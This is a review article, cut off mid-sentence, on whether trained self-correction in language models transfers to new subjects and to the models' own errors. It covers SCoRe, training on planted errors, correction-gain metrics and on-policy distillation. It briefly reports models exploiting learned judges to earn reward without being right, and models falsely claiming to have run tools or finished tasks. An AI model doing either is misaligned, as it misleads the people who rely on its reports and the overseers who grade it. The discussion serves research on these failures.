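# Whether trained self-correction transfers to new domains and unfamiliar errors

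## What self-correction is and what counts as transfer

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model finds and repairs an error in its own output without being told there is one. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. Since about 2022, researchers have trained models to reject a step they have already written and replace it with a better one. Most of that training uses mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the result.

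People also rely on these models for many other tasks. A model may misdate a treaty, argue badly about a contract, or make a false action claim, meaning it says it ran a tool, checked a source or finished a task when it did not. Algebra exercises contain no such errors. Transfer here means that correction improves on subjects, error types or settings absent from the training data. Whether a study finds transfer depends partly on which part of correction it measures and on what its designers count as new.

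### The four steps of a correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real mistake by a model. The model was told that a number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and was asked what remainder (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) leaves. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder of 192 as 1. The correct remainder is 3, since 7 × 27 = 189. When a second prompt suggested that there might be an error, the model replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and answered 3.

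A full correction of this slip has four steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty line, repairing it, and telling the user. (Noticing is a matter of output here. The model writes that something is off, or labels the solution incorrect when asked; nothing follows about awareness.)

A model can manage one step and fail the next. It might notice a problem but look in the wrong place, writing "let me double-check", recomputing 4 × 6 × 8, getting 192 again and keeping the answer 1. It might go to the right line but take 7 × 28 = 196 as the nearest multiple and answer 4, another wrong remainder. Or it might put 3 in the last line and never mention that it had said 1. The real example ends this way, with a fresh solution that reaches the right number but doesn't mention the earlier one. That omission does no harm if the 1 stayed in the model's private working, but it matters a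 good deal if the user has already copied the 1 into a spreadsheet. A model can also tell the user about an error without repairing it. A retraction is a model's statement that something it has just asserted is wrong, whether or not it then supplies the right answer.

Researchers who measure finding and correcting errors separately find that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five puzzle-like tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, named the right step (or rightly reported no mistake) 52.87% of the time. The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake and had it rewrite its solution from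 that step on. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it rewrote from a random step. Knowing the location clearly helped, but the title's "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result, because more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested how well models notice and repair errors on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. When shown its own wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of them incorrect but repaired only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku judged 10.1% incorrect and repaired 29.1%. So a model can repair errors it does not notice, presumably by solving the problem again and reaching a different answer. The study is a small single-author preprint on old models, and it measured noticing only on wrong solutions,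 so a model that judged every solution incorrect would score 100%. A prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) numbers the steps and has the model give the number of the first critical error, or 0 if the reasoning is sound. Using this prompt on sound solutions as well as faulty ones also shows how often a model finds errors that aren't there.

### Why researchers turned from prompting to training

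Several early papers reported that models improved when a prompt told them to criticise and revise their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore reconsidered only wrong answers and had no chance to change a correct one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but fell to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two without it. GPT-4, tested without the key on a sample of 200 problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. The largest drop was on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to reconsider seems to have pushed it towards them.

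A survey the next year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reached much the same conclusion from a wider body of work. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produced self-correction in general tasks. Some reported successes had started from needlessly weak prompts, and the gains attributed to review came from instructions the model should have had at the outset. The exception was tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. For other tasks, self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or with further training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000 examples. Outside feedback is often missing when people use a model, so training was the obvious thing to try.

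Later results have weakened this general conclusion. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, prompted five newer models to review their answers and found that, pooled across models, accuracy or score rose on every benchmark. The gains were largest on satisfiability puzzles, which involve assigning true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. The models changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all these problems, compared with up to 13.25% on harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with taking a majority vote over several independent answers, a comparison Huang and colleagues had called for, so part of the gain may come simply from having a second try.

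### Two training routes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. Researchers collect example responses, in this case an error followed by its repair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce similar text. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, built an early version with a separate correcting model. They sampled many solutions to each problem, scored them automatically, and paired lower-scoring solutions with higher-scoring ones, favouring pairs in which the two solutions were similar. They then trained the corrector to turn the worse solution into the better one. On GSM8K, with answers written as short programs, accuracy rose from 8.57% to 21.26%.

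Later methods put the error and its correction in one model's continuous output. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several of these methods, including S3C-Math, which inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and uses 927,000 training examples. The paper's new method follows a wrong step with a stock phrase that marks the error, then gives the right step. It uses preference training, which is halfway between imitation and the other main route, to teach the model to favor this continuation over one that carries on from the mistake.

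In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a problem, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known result. For code, a compiler marked the attempts. This training doesn't require examples of corrections, because if going back over a step leads to more right answers, the model learns to do it more often.

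It need not, though. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a model can earn the same reward by getting the problem right the first time and leaving its answer alone, and in their experiments ordinary reinforcement learning drifted that way. (Their own method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right one.)

Developers combine the two routes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since extended to cover DeepSeek's models, describes a sequence of four stages: supervised fine-tuning, rule-based reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, imitation of the model's own best outputs mixed with other material, and further reinforcement learning across all kinds of task. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished commercial model which part of its training produced its habits of correction.

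Training self-correction by imitation or reinforcement learning requires grading many solutions. Imitation requires knowing which of two solutions is better, and reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. In mathematics and code, programs can supply these grades by matching answers or running tests. A learned judge could grade essays or historical claims, but DeepSeek's researchers avoided using one for reasoning tasks because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such judges, earning reward without being right. Some training has gone beyond mathematics and code. Welleck and colleagues also trained correctors to include required words and to remove toxic language, because a word count and a classifier could score the results. No comparably simple program can check a claim about a medieval charter. Rewarding a correct final answer also gives the model no credit for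 telling the user about the wrong answer that came before it.

### Correction gain

Higher accuracy after training is weak evidence of better correction, since the model may just make fewer mistakes to begin with. Correction gain separates the two:

correction gain = final accuracy − first-answer accuracy = share repaired − share spoiled

Both shares are fractions of all problems. Suppose that a model first gets 60 of 100 problems right, repairs 2 of its wrong answers and spoils 1 of its right ones. It ends at 61, a gain of 1. After training it first gets 70 right, again repairs 2 and spoils 1, and ends at 71. Accuracy has risen by 10 points and correction gain not at all. (The model did repair 2 errors out of 30 instead of 2 out of 40, so its success per error went up slightly. With counts this small nobody should build on that, but in a large study the repair rate per error deserves its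 own figure.)

The gain can also mislead in the other direction. Kumar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics before any correction training, and again after training it to imitate pairs of answers in which the first was sometimes wrong and the second was always right.

| | First answer right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final answer right | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
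| Worked example, before training | 60 | 2 | 1 | 61 | +1 |
| Worked example, after training | 70 | 2 | 1 | 71 | +1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, before training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, after imitating answer pairs | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% | 0 |

The gain from the first to the final score improved by 11.2 points because the model stopped changing its answers, and it repaired none of them. In a study that reports only this gain, the change would look like progress in self-correction, so studies also need to report what share of answers the model repaired and what share it spoiled.

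### Four kinds of novelty

The word "transfer" covers at least four different changes between training and test.

The plainest kind of transfer is to a new subject, but researchers differ widely on what counts as new. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trains models on two sets of mathematics problems and reports "out-of-domain" results on 385 mathematics problems from Chinese university entrance exams and 272 undergraduate problems in science and engineering. These problems are new, but checking them takes mostly the same skills that the model needed in training.

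These scores are also final accuracies, so they have the difficulty just described. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 57.4% to 68.3% on the Chinese exam problems after the full training, but it had already reached 67.0% after a first stage that trained it to prefer right next steps over wrong ones and contained no corrections. For Qwen2-7B-SFT, the first stage made no difference on the science problems, and the correction stage added 8.1 points. The second result looks more like transfer than the first, though final accuracy alone cannot establish it.

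A test can instead keep the subject and change the type of error. For example, a model trained to correct arithmetic slips could be tested on solutions that misread the question but calculate correctly. Li divided errors on word problems into calculation, logic and setup. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's total and 22% of the total for the more accurate DeepSeek model, which also repaired a smaller share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. This is a conjecture, because the DeepSeek figures come from only 30 errors and the models themselves did the sorting. If it is right, a model that stops making arithmetic slips during training would be left with the kinds of error that its correction examples covered least.

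Errors also differ in origin. A planted error is one that a researcher or another model wrote and inserted into the text, while an own error is one the model made while generating. Planted errors give the experimenter control, because what is wrong and where is already known. An own error is likely to be harder to correct, because the gap in knowledge that produced it may also hide it. Where the error appears matters too. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most of the models tested corrected errors in outside text more readily than errors that appeared in their own answers.

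The last change is in the audience. In training, the model typically fixes an error within its reasoning, before anyone has relied on it. Once a reply has been sent, correcting an error means telling the user, who may have already acted on it. A model could become very good at fixing errors in its reasoning without becoming any more likely to retract errors in replies it has already sent.

Experiments often change several of these at once. Suppose a model is trained on errors planted in algebra and tested on a false date in its own reply to a user. Correcting the date would be impressive, but if the model failed, we could not tell whether the obstacle was the change of subject to history, the type of error, its origin, or the need to admit it to the user.

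### Three hypotheses about what training builds

A model trained to correct itself in mathematics might write that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1658, even though it gives the right year, 1648, when asked only for the date. That correct answer shows that the model knows the date. Without that knowledge it could not correct the error, whatever its training had taught it. Three accounts of the training predict different things about this error.

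On one account, the training builds a general error monitor that registers likely mistakes regardless of subject. The model should then change 1658 to 1648 more often than it did before training and leave correct dates alone. Tyen and colleagues offer an early hint that error-finding can generalise. They trained a small classifier to locate mistakes in four of their five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each task held out in turn. The classifier did better than a much larger prompted model on four of the five held-out tasks. On a bracket-matching task it scored 33.57% against 10.98%; on logical deduction it lost narrowly, 6.00% against 6.67%. None of these scores reached the 60% to 70% that the researchers estimated a locator needs before its output is worth acting on. The classifier was also a separate model, and all five tasks were step-by-step puzzles, which are very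 different from questions about treaties.

Alternatively, training may build checking routines tied to a subject, such as substituting a solution back into the equation, recomputing a sum by another method or running a program on a test case. The false date would then go uncorrected as often as before, since no routine applies to it, while a chemistry problem that depends on arithmetic would benefit. Stav and colleagues found that, across the sub-tasks of one reasoning benchmark, the gain from prompted review was larger where a model could more easily verify the answer (a rank correlation of 0.65, with other language models rating verifiability). On tasks such as recommending films, the gain was negligible or negative. This pattern fits the routines account but is weak evidence against a general monitor, which would presumably also do better where checking is easy. The study also did not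 compare models before and after correction training.

The deflationary account is that training teaches a style of hesitation. The model learns to write hesitation markers, such as "Wait" or "let me double-check", because its training text is full of them. *Self-Correction Bench* reports at least one such marker in 99% of the examples in two public collections of text from reasoning models. In the treaty example, this account predicts that the model pauses over 1658 more often than before training, pauses about as often over correct dates, and gets no more dates right than it would without pausing. Some measurements cannot distinguish this from real correction. For instance, *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* identifies self-correction in model output by searching for the same stock phrases it added to the training data, so the frequency it reports would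 rise even if the model had learned only the phrases.

The accounts can be true together, and the hesitation account conflicts with the other less than it first appears to. When *Self-Correction Bench* appended the word "Wait" to wrong answers, models began to correct errors they had let pass. A word learned as style can evidently trigger a check that the model could already perform. Counting markers therefore won't decide between the hypotheses. It is more informative to measure how much more often the markers follow wrong answers than right ones, and how many answers improve afterwards.

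## Training on planted mistakes and testing on the model's own

If a model has learned to correct errors in prepared text but fails to correct its own errors on the same kind of problem, a change of subject cannot explain the failure. Several research groups have made this comparison, nearly always in mathematics or small puzzles. They attribute the failures to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later.

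### Why imitating recorded corrections fails

Before they built SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), Kumar and colleagues tried training a model to imitate examples of successful correction. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and then review each answer. They told the model that the answer might contain an error, but not whether it did. They built two training sets from these first and second attempts. One followed an earlier method called STaR and kept only the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, whether or not the model had made that correction itself. They trained a copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 500 held-out problems.

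| Training | First answer right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final answer right | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| Successful corrections (STaR) | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% | −14.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% | +0.4 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
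| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

Training on successful corrections made the model worse at reviewing. Every example ended in a change, so nothing discouraged the model from changing a right answer. Adding examples of right answers left alone prevented most of these harmful changes, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. Training on the paired answers worked slightly better, again mostly because the model made fewer right answers wrong.

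Kumar and colleagues found two separate faults behind these numbers. The first, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the trained models made only small edits to their first answers, or none at all. The second is distribution shift, which they showed by testing the model trained on paired answers at intervals during its training. Its repair rate rose on a fixed set of first answers it had written before training began, even for problems outside the training set, but fell on first answers it wrote afresh at each test. The fixed answers came from an earlier stage of the same model, and even that difference was enough to stop the improvement from carrying over to the new answers. Harder remaining errors probably don't explain the fall, because the model's first-answer accuracy hardly changed (52.6% before training and 52.4% after).

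### What SCoRe's two stages optimise

Reinforcement learning addresses the shift because the model trains on attempts it has just made, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only a right second answer, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow and the model changed its answer less often as training went on. Repeating a right answer still earned as much reward as correcting a wrong one, and SCoRe addresses this in two stages.

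Stage I rewards only the second answer and holds the first attempt in place:

maximise: reward(second answer) − β₂ × drift(first attempt)

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. For MATH, the weight β₂ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary drift penalty in this kind of training. This keeps the first attempts close to the original model's, including their mistakes, so the model can raise its reward only by writing better second attempts.

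Stage II lets the first attempt change too and rewards both answers. It also adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward of second answer − reward of first answer)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the four possible outcomes earn the following.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
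| Right | Right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus doesn't encourage the model to fail on purpose. Failing and then recovering would give a total reward of 11, compared with 2 for being right twice, but the first attempt still gets a higher reward for being right.

### How much SCoRe gained

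On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4 points of accuracy when it reviewed its answers, while the original model lost 11.2, a difference of 15.6 points. Most of that difference (14.4 points) came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The original model's 11.2-point loss is also an easy baseline to beat. With a different prompting method, Self-Refine, the original model lost only 1.0 point, which reduces SCoRe's improvement to 5.4 points.

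The imitation baseline, trained on paired answers, is a better comparison. SCoRe's correction gain was 2.6 points higher and its final accuracy 10.2 points higher. Converted into counts, SCoRe repaired 29 of its 200 wrong answers and the baseline 27 of its 238, while SCoRe spoiled 7 right answers and the baseline 18. That is decent evidence that SCoRe learned when not to change an answer, and thin evidence that it got better at repair. (On code the contrast was sharper, since the imitation baseline repaired another model's programs about as well as SCoRe did but lost accuracy when reviewing its own.)

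In the conference version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The correction gain fell to 2.2 points without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. It fell to 0.2 when they removed the first attempts that the model generates during training. This is the paper's most direct evidence that practice on the model's own errors matters, though it is a single figure from a single benchmark. They also tested a much smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Training raised its first-answer accuracy from 16.8% to 23.0%, and review added only 1.0 point.

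Kumar and colleagues also tested whether adding self-correction improves on majority voting alone, using 32 solutions per problem in both cases. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. A vote after 16 first attempts and 16 corrections raised it by 10.5 points, so SCoRe's corrections helped more than the same number of new attempts.

### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

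Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and training on planted errors would be a way to teach the same skill with less. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took the idea from research on self-driving cars. A driving system that had learned only from good driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its engineers reduced the problem by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

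Wu and colleagues used three small models, versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model on each of two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One copy was trained only on correct worked solutions. For the other, 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors and the rest were correct. Each planted error was a wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step, with 96252. The researchers masked the wrong step from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the error stayed in the model's input but the model learned to produce only the admission and the correction.

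To make the planted errors realistic, they looked at the mistakes that models trained on correct solutions made, such as missed carries, and wrote a program to plant the same kinds. They tested the program on multiplication by taking 100 solutions in which the copy trained on correct solutions had made a mistake, and generating 10,000 errors for each faulty step. The program reproduced the exact mistake at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. In 70% of Qwen's cases, it gave the exact mistake a probability above 15%.

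For the test, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as noticed if the model next wrote the trained phrase, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Trained Qwen noticed 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of own errors. For Gemma in multiplication the rates were 83% and 20%. Only Qwen in multiplication went on noticing most errors, with a fall from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate dropped from 99% to 40%. (The "own" errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions. That copy shares the tested model's starting point and task, so its errors are close relatives of the tested model's own, though not quite the same.)

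Final accuracy improved by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The training therefore failed more completely on the models' own errors than it did at improving final accuracy.

Models sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues say this happened almost every time a model flagged an error without correcting it, but also that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct. These claims are hard to reconcile. Qwen flagged about 38 of every 100 of its own errors without correcting them, so the first claim implies nearly 38 repeats. The second implies only 15, a quarter of the 60 errors left uncorrected. It is therefore unclear how often models repeated an error they had flagged.

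The researchers tested some other explanations. Checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, which might have prevented correction, so they added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. Correction still collapsed on the models' own errors. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words did not close the gap in multiplication, and giving the admission and the repair more weight during training did not close it for Qwen. The researchers did not count how often the models announced mistakes in correct steps. They also did not train a model by reinforcement learning on these tasks, so their argument that it would do better relies on other work.

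### Why matching the errors was not enough

It seems odd that a model could train on the very slips it makes and still miss them. But the match was between wrong steps, and a model responds to the whole text before it. A bound in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026), a paper on a different training problem, makes the distinction precise:

failure rate on own text ≤ failure rate on training text + TV

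TV, the total variation distance between the two sources of text, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In multiplication, Qwen failed to correct 1% of planted errors and 60% of its own errors. By this bound, the distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.59, even though the planting program could reproduce 95.3% of the slips themselves.

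The difference probably lies in which steps contained the errors. The copy of Qwen trained on correct solutions solved 92% of the multiplication problems, so most planted errors must have been in steps that Qwen would have got right. Qwen could catch those errors by comparing the written step with the one it would have produced. This comparison would miss Qwen's own errors, because there the two steps are the same. It would also explain the repeated errors, since recalculating gives the same wrong number. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that errors repeat because the wrong step remains the model's most likely choice, but they leave the mechanism open. The comparison can't fully explain the results, because Qwen still detected 78% of its own multiplication errors.

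*SCOPE* (2026), however, had a model with 7 billion parameters continue wrong solutions written by a smaller model. The larger model recovered more often, by up to 19.4 points, from solutions to which it assigned high probability than from those to which it assigned low probability. So an error is not harder to escape just because the text around it resembles the model's own writing. The low-probability solutions may be confused throughout, whereas Wu and colleagues planted single slips in otherwise sound work.

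### Correction data that did help

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) got what looks like the opposite result with planted errors. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. To keep the arithmetic easy, all sums used remainders after division by 23. They planted false starts, in which the solution names a quantity it can't yet compute, a marker cancels the step, and the solution continues. In the version with the most errors, each step had a 50% chance of beginning with a false start.

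Training on false starts raised accuracy from 78% to about 94% on problems needing 23 operations, although the training problems needed at most 15. Both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of text, so the one given false starts was trained on fewer problems. Masking the errors from the loss was generally unnecessary. Even crude false starts helped. Ye and colleagues made some by naming a quantity from later in the solution, which was not always a mistake. With these at 20% of steps, accuracy reached 91% on one set of 23-operation problems, but at 50% it fell to 61%, well below the result without planted errors.

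Several differences in design could explain why Ye and colleagues succeeded where Wu and colleagues failed. Ye and colleagues emphasize timing most. They took models already trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on the same corrections with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. With false starts at 20% of steps, accuracy on the same 23-operation problems ended between 63% and 79%, depending on the settings, compared with 78% for the model trained without errors. Retraining all the weights on as much text as in the original training raised accuracy to 88%, and including the corrections from the start gave 92%. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, and did so fairly briefly, with 10,000 updates on four solutions each. But they don't mention restricting which weights were trained, as LoRA does, so the two fine-tuning failures may have different causes.

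The errors also differ. A model can spot a false start by checking whether the quantities it needs are already in the text, and can repair it by naming a different quantity. A multiplication slip requires the model to redo the calculation it just got wrong. This difference may explain part of the contrast, but a bad Sudoku move is also visible on the grid, and Qwen noticed only 8% of its own.

The two papers also measured different things. Ye and colleagues reported final accuracy, which can rise because a model makes fewer false starts. Their models trained with false starts at 20% of steps cancelled fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. That is enough to account for the 14-point rise in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the cancelling caused it.

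Even in their setting, where correction data worked, a model's own errors were harder to detect than errors in general. Using models trained only on correct solutions, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether a named quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected the problem at only about 60% of the models' own first mistakes.

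No one has yet trained a model from scratch on multiplication with planted errors and then applied Wu and colleagues' cut-off test. Until someone does, the safest reading is that planted errors can improve reasoning when they are part of a model's main training, while brief training on them afterwards mostly teaches the model to correct planted errors.

### Training on own errors since SCoRe

Wu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has since become the dominant way to train reasoning and self-correction. It often works on one long chain of reasoning instead of SCoRe's two separate attempts. In the conference version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's January 2025 report led to interest in reproducing such training, and they suggest that the new training frameworks could also be used to study self-correction. They describe that setting as substantially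 different from theirs, though some of the new methods also train in stages or reward progress along the way. In a long chain, a model routinely encounters its own errors and can correct them before it finishes. Because there is no longer a separate first answer, researchers have to find one inside the reasoning before they can calculate a correction gain.

Training a model on its own errors doesn't guarantee that it learns to correct them. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next word. The student trained only on problems it was currently failing. When its solution had gone wrong, the teacher was predicting how a wrong solution continues, so its guidance could reinforce the mistake. The student matched the teacher more closely, but its accuracy on new problems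 fell. SCoRe's reward does not have this flaw, because it depends on whether the second answer is right, not on how plausibly the text continues.

*Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) trains a diffusion model to fill in grid puzzles by gradually removing noise. The training adds noise to the model's own predictions, which may be partly wrong, and teaches the model to recover the valid grid. This approach is much like SCoRe's, but its success on grids is only weak evidence that it would work in language models.

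Recent tests of language models still tend to look at one source of error at a time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' reasoning, and the models fixed them mid-solution in 27% of continuations. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined 15,200 solutions by four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. It attributes the models' failure to correct themselves mainly to not noticing errors while writing. Even when the error was located for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. The two papers used different models and tasks, so their results can't show whether models correct planted errors more or less often than their own.

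Wu and colleagues' result is therefore still the clearest warning for tests of transfer, because it shows that correction can fail when the source of the errors changes, even if the subject stays the same. A model trained on planted algebra errors might miss a false date in its own reply because the error is its own, as with Qwen's failure at multiplication, rather than because the subject is history. To find out, researchers would also need to test the model on its own errors in algebra.

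## Training in mathematics or code and testing in other subjects

### From one set of programming problems to another

Kumar and colleagues ran one experiment that tested a model on its own errors and changed only the set of problems between training and testing. They used SCoRe to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then tested it on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, where the model has to write a function without seeing the tests used to grade it. As in the mathematics experiments, the model reviewed its first answer.

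| Method | First program right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final program right | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| No training, Self-Refine prompts | 53.7% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 52.5% | −1.2 |
| Imitation of wrong programs paired with right ones | 56.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the percentages convert into counts. After SCoRe training, the model repaired 25 of its 78 wrong programs, compared with 13 of 76 before. It also broke 5 working programs instead of 8. Most of the benefit came from the extra repairs, whereas in mathematics almost all of it came from leaving right answers alone. First-answer accuracy fell slightly, so better first attempts can't explain the higher final score. This is good evidence that trained correction can transfer to a different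 dataset, although twelve extra repairs is a small number.

Imitation did not survive it, although the model trained on paired programs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty MBPP programs by PaLM 2, nearly level with SCoRe's 60.6%. (The two tests differ in both the author of the errors and the collection of problems, so the comparison doesn't show which change did the damage.)

MBPP and HumanEval are similar, though. Both ask for small Python functions, and the same checks work on both, such as tracing the function by hand on a sample input. Kumar and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and code, and they report no benchmark results for either model on the other's subject.

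### Why final accuracy cannot settle the question

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Self-correction for OOD generalization*, Bannihatti Kumar, Rao and Raghunathan directly examine whether correction training helps on data unlike the training set. They fine-tuned models on one dataset, using either self-refinement or STaR, and report an improvement of 1.6% to 2% on a different dataset. They call these results initial. The abstract doesn't specify the models, datasets or baseline, or whether the improvement is in correction gain or final accuracy.

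Better first answers alone can raise final accuracy, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They trained one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on single attempts, with no practice at reviewing. Its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 61.8%. After reviewing its answers, it scored 59.4%, which is 18 points above the untrained model's final score of 41.4%. Reviewing lowered the trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points, so comparing only the final scores could wrongly suggest that training greatly improved self-correction.

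A model could also score higher in a new subject only because it has learned to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

Unchanged final accuracy is also ambiguous. A model could make more errors in physics and also correct more of them, and neither change would be visible if its score stayed at 50%.

### From one science to another

Training that focuses on the exact point of an error might generalize better than training on whole solutions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) based a method called ROSD (Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation) on this idea. As in other forms of on-policy distillation, the model learns to match a teacher word by word on its own attempts, but in ROSD the teacher is a copy of the same model with extra help.

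In SDPO, an earlier method, the teacher is given a complete correct solution as extra help. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly this teacher pushed the student to change different parts of wrong attempts, and found that the push was strongest in the sound steps before the first error. On biology questions, the average divergence between student and teacher was 0.98 in those steps and 0.89 in the sentence containing the error. The student was mostly learning to imitate the wording of the reference solution.

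ROSD replaces the full solution with a diagnosis. The model compares its wrong attempt with the shortest correct attempt at the same problem, quotes the first faulty sentence and explains how to fix it. The teacher receives only the explanation. Training then minimises

loss = sum over words of mask × divergence(student, teacher)

where the mask is 0 before the faulty sentence and 1 from that sentence onward. If the program can't find the quoted sentence in the attempt, it applies the loss to the whole attempt.

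This training could teach the student to prevent errors or to recover from them. At the start of the faulty sentence, the teacher steers the student towards a better step, which prevents the error. Later in the sentence, the error is already in the text, so the teacher may steer the student towards recovery. Only recovery is self-correction, and Zhao and colleagues report only final accuracy, which doesn't separate the two. They did observe that the first error moved later in the response as training went on, and they read this as a sign that errors were becoming rarer, which suggests prevention. The model also located errors during training by looking at a correct solution, which it doesn't have when it is tested.

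Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B separately on questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science, and on a tool-use dataset in which the model must choose the right software call. Their main comparison was with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem and scores each against the others:

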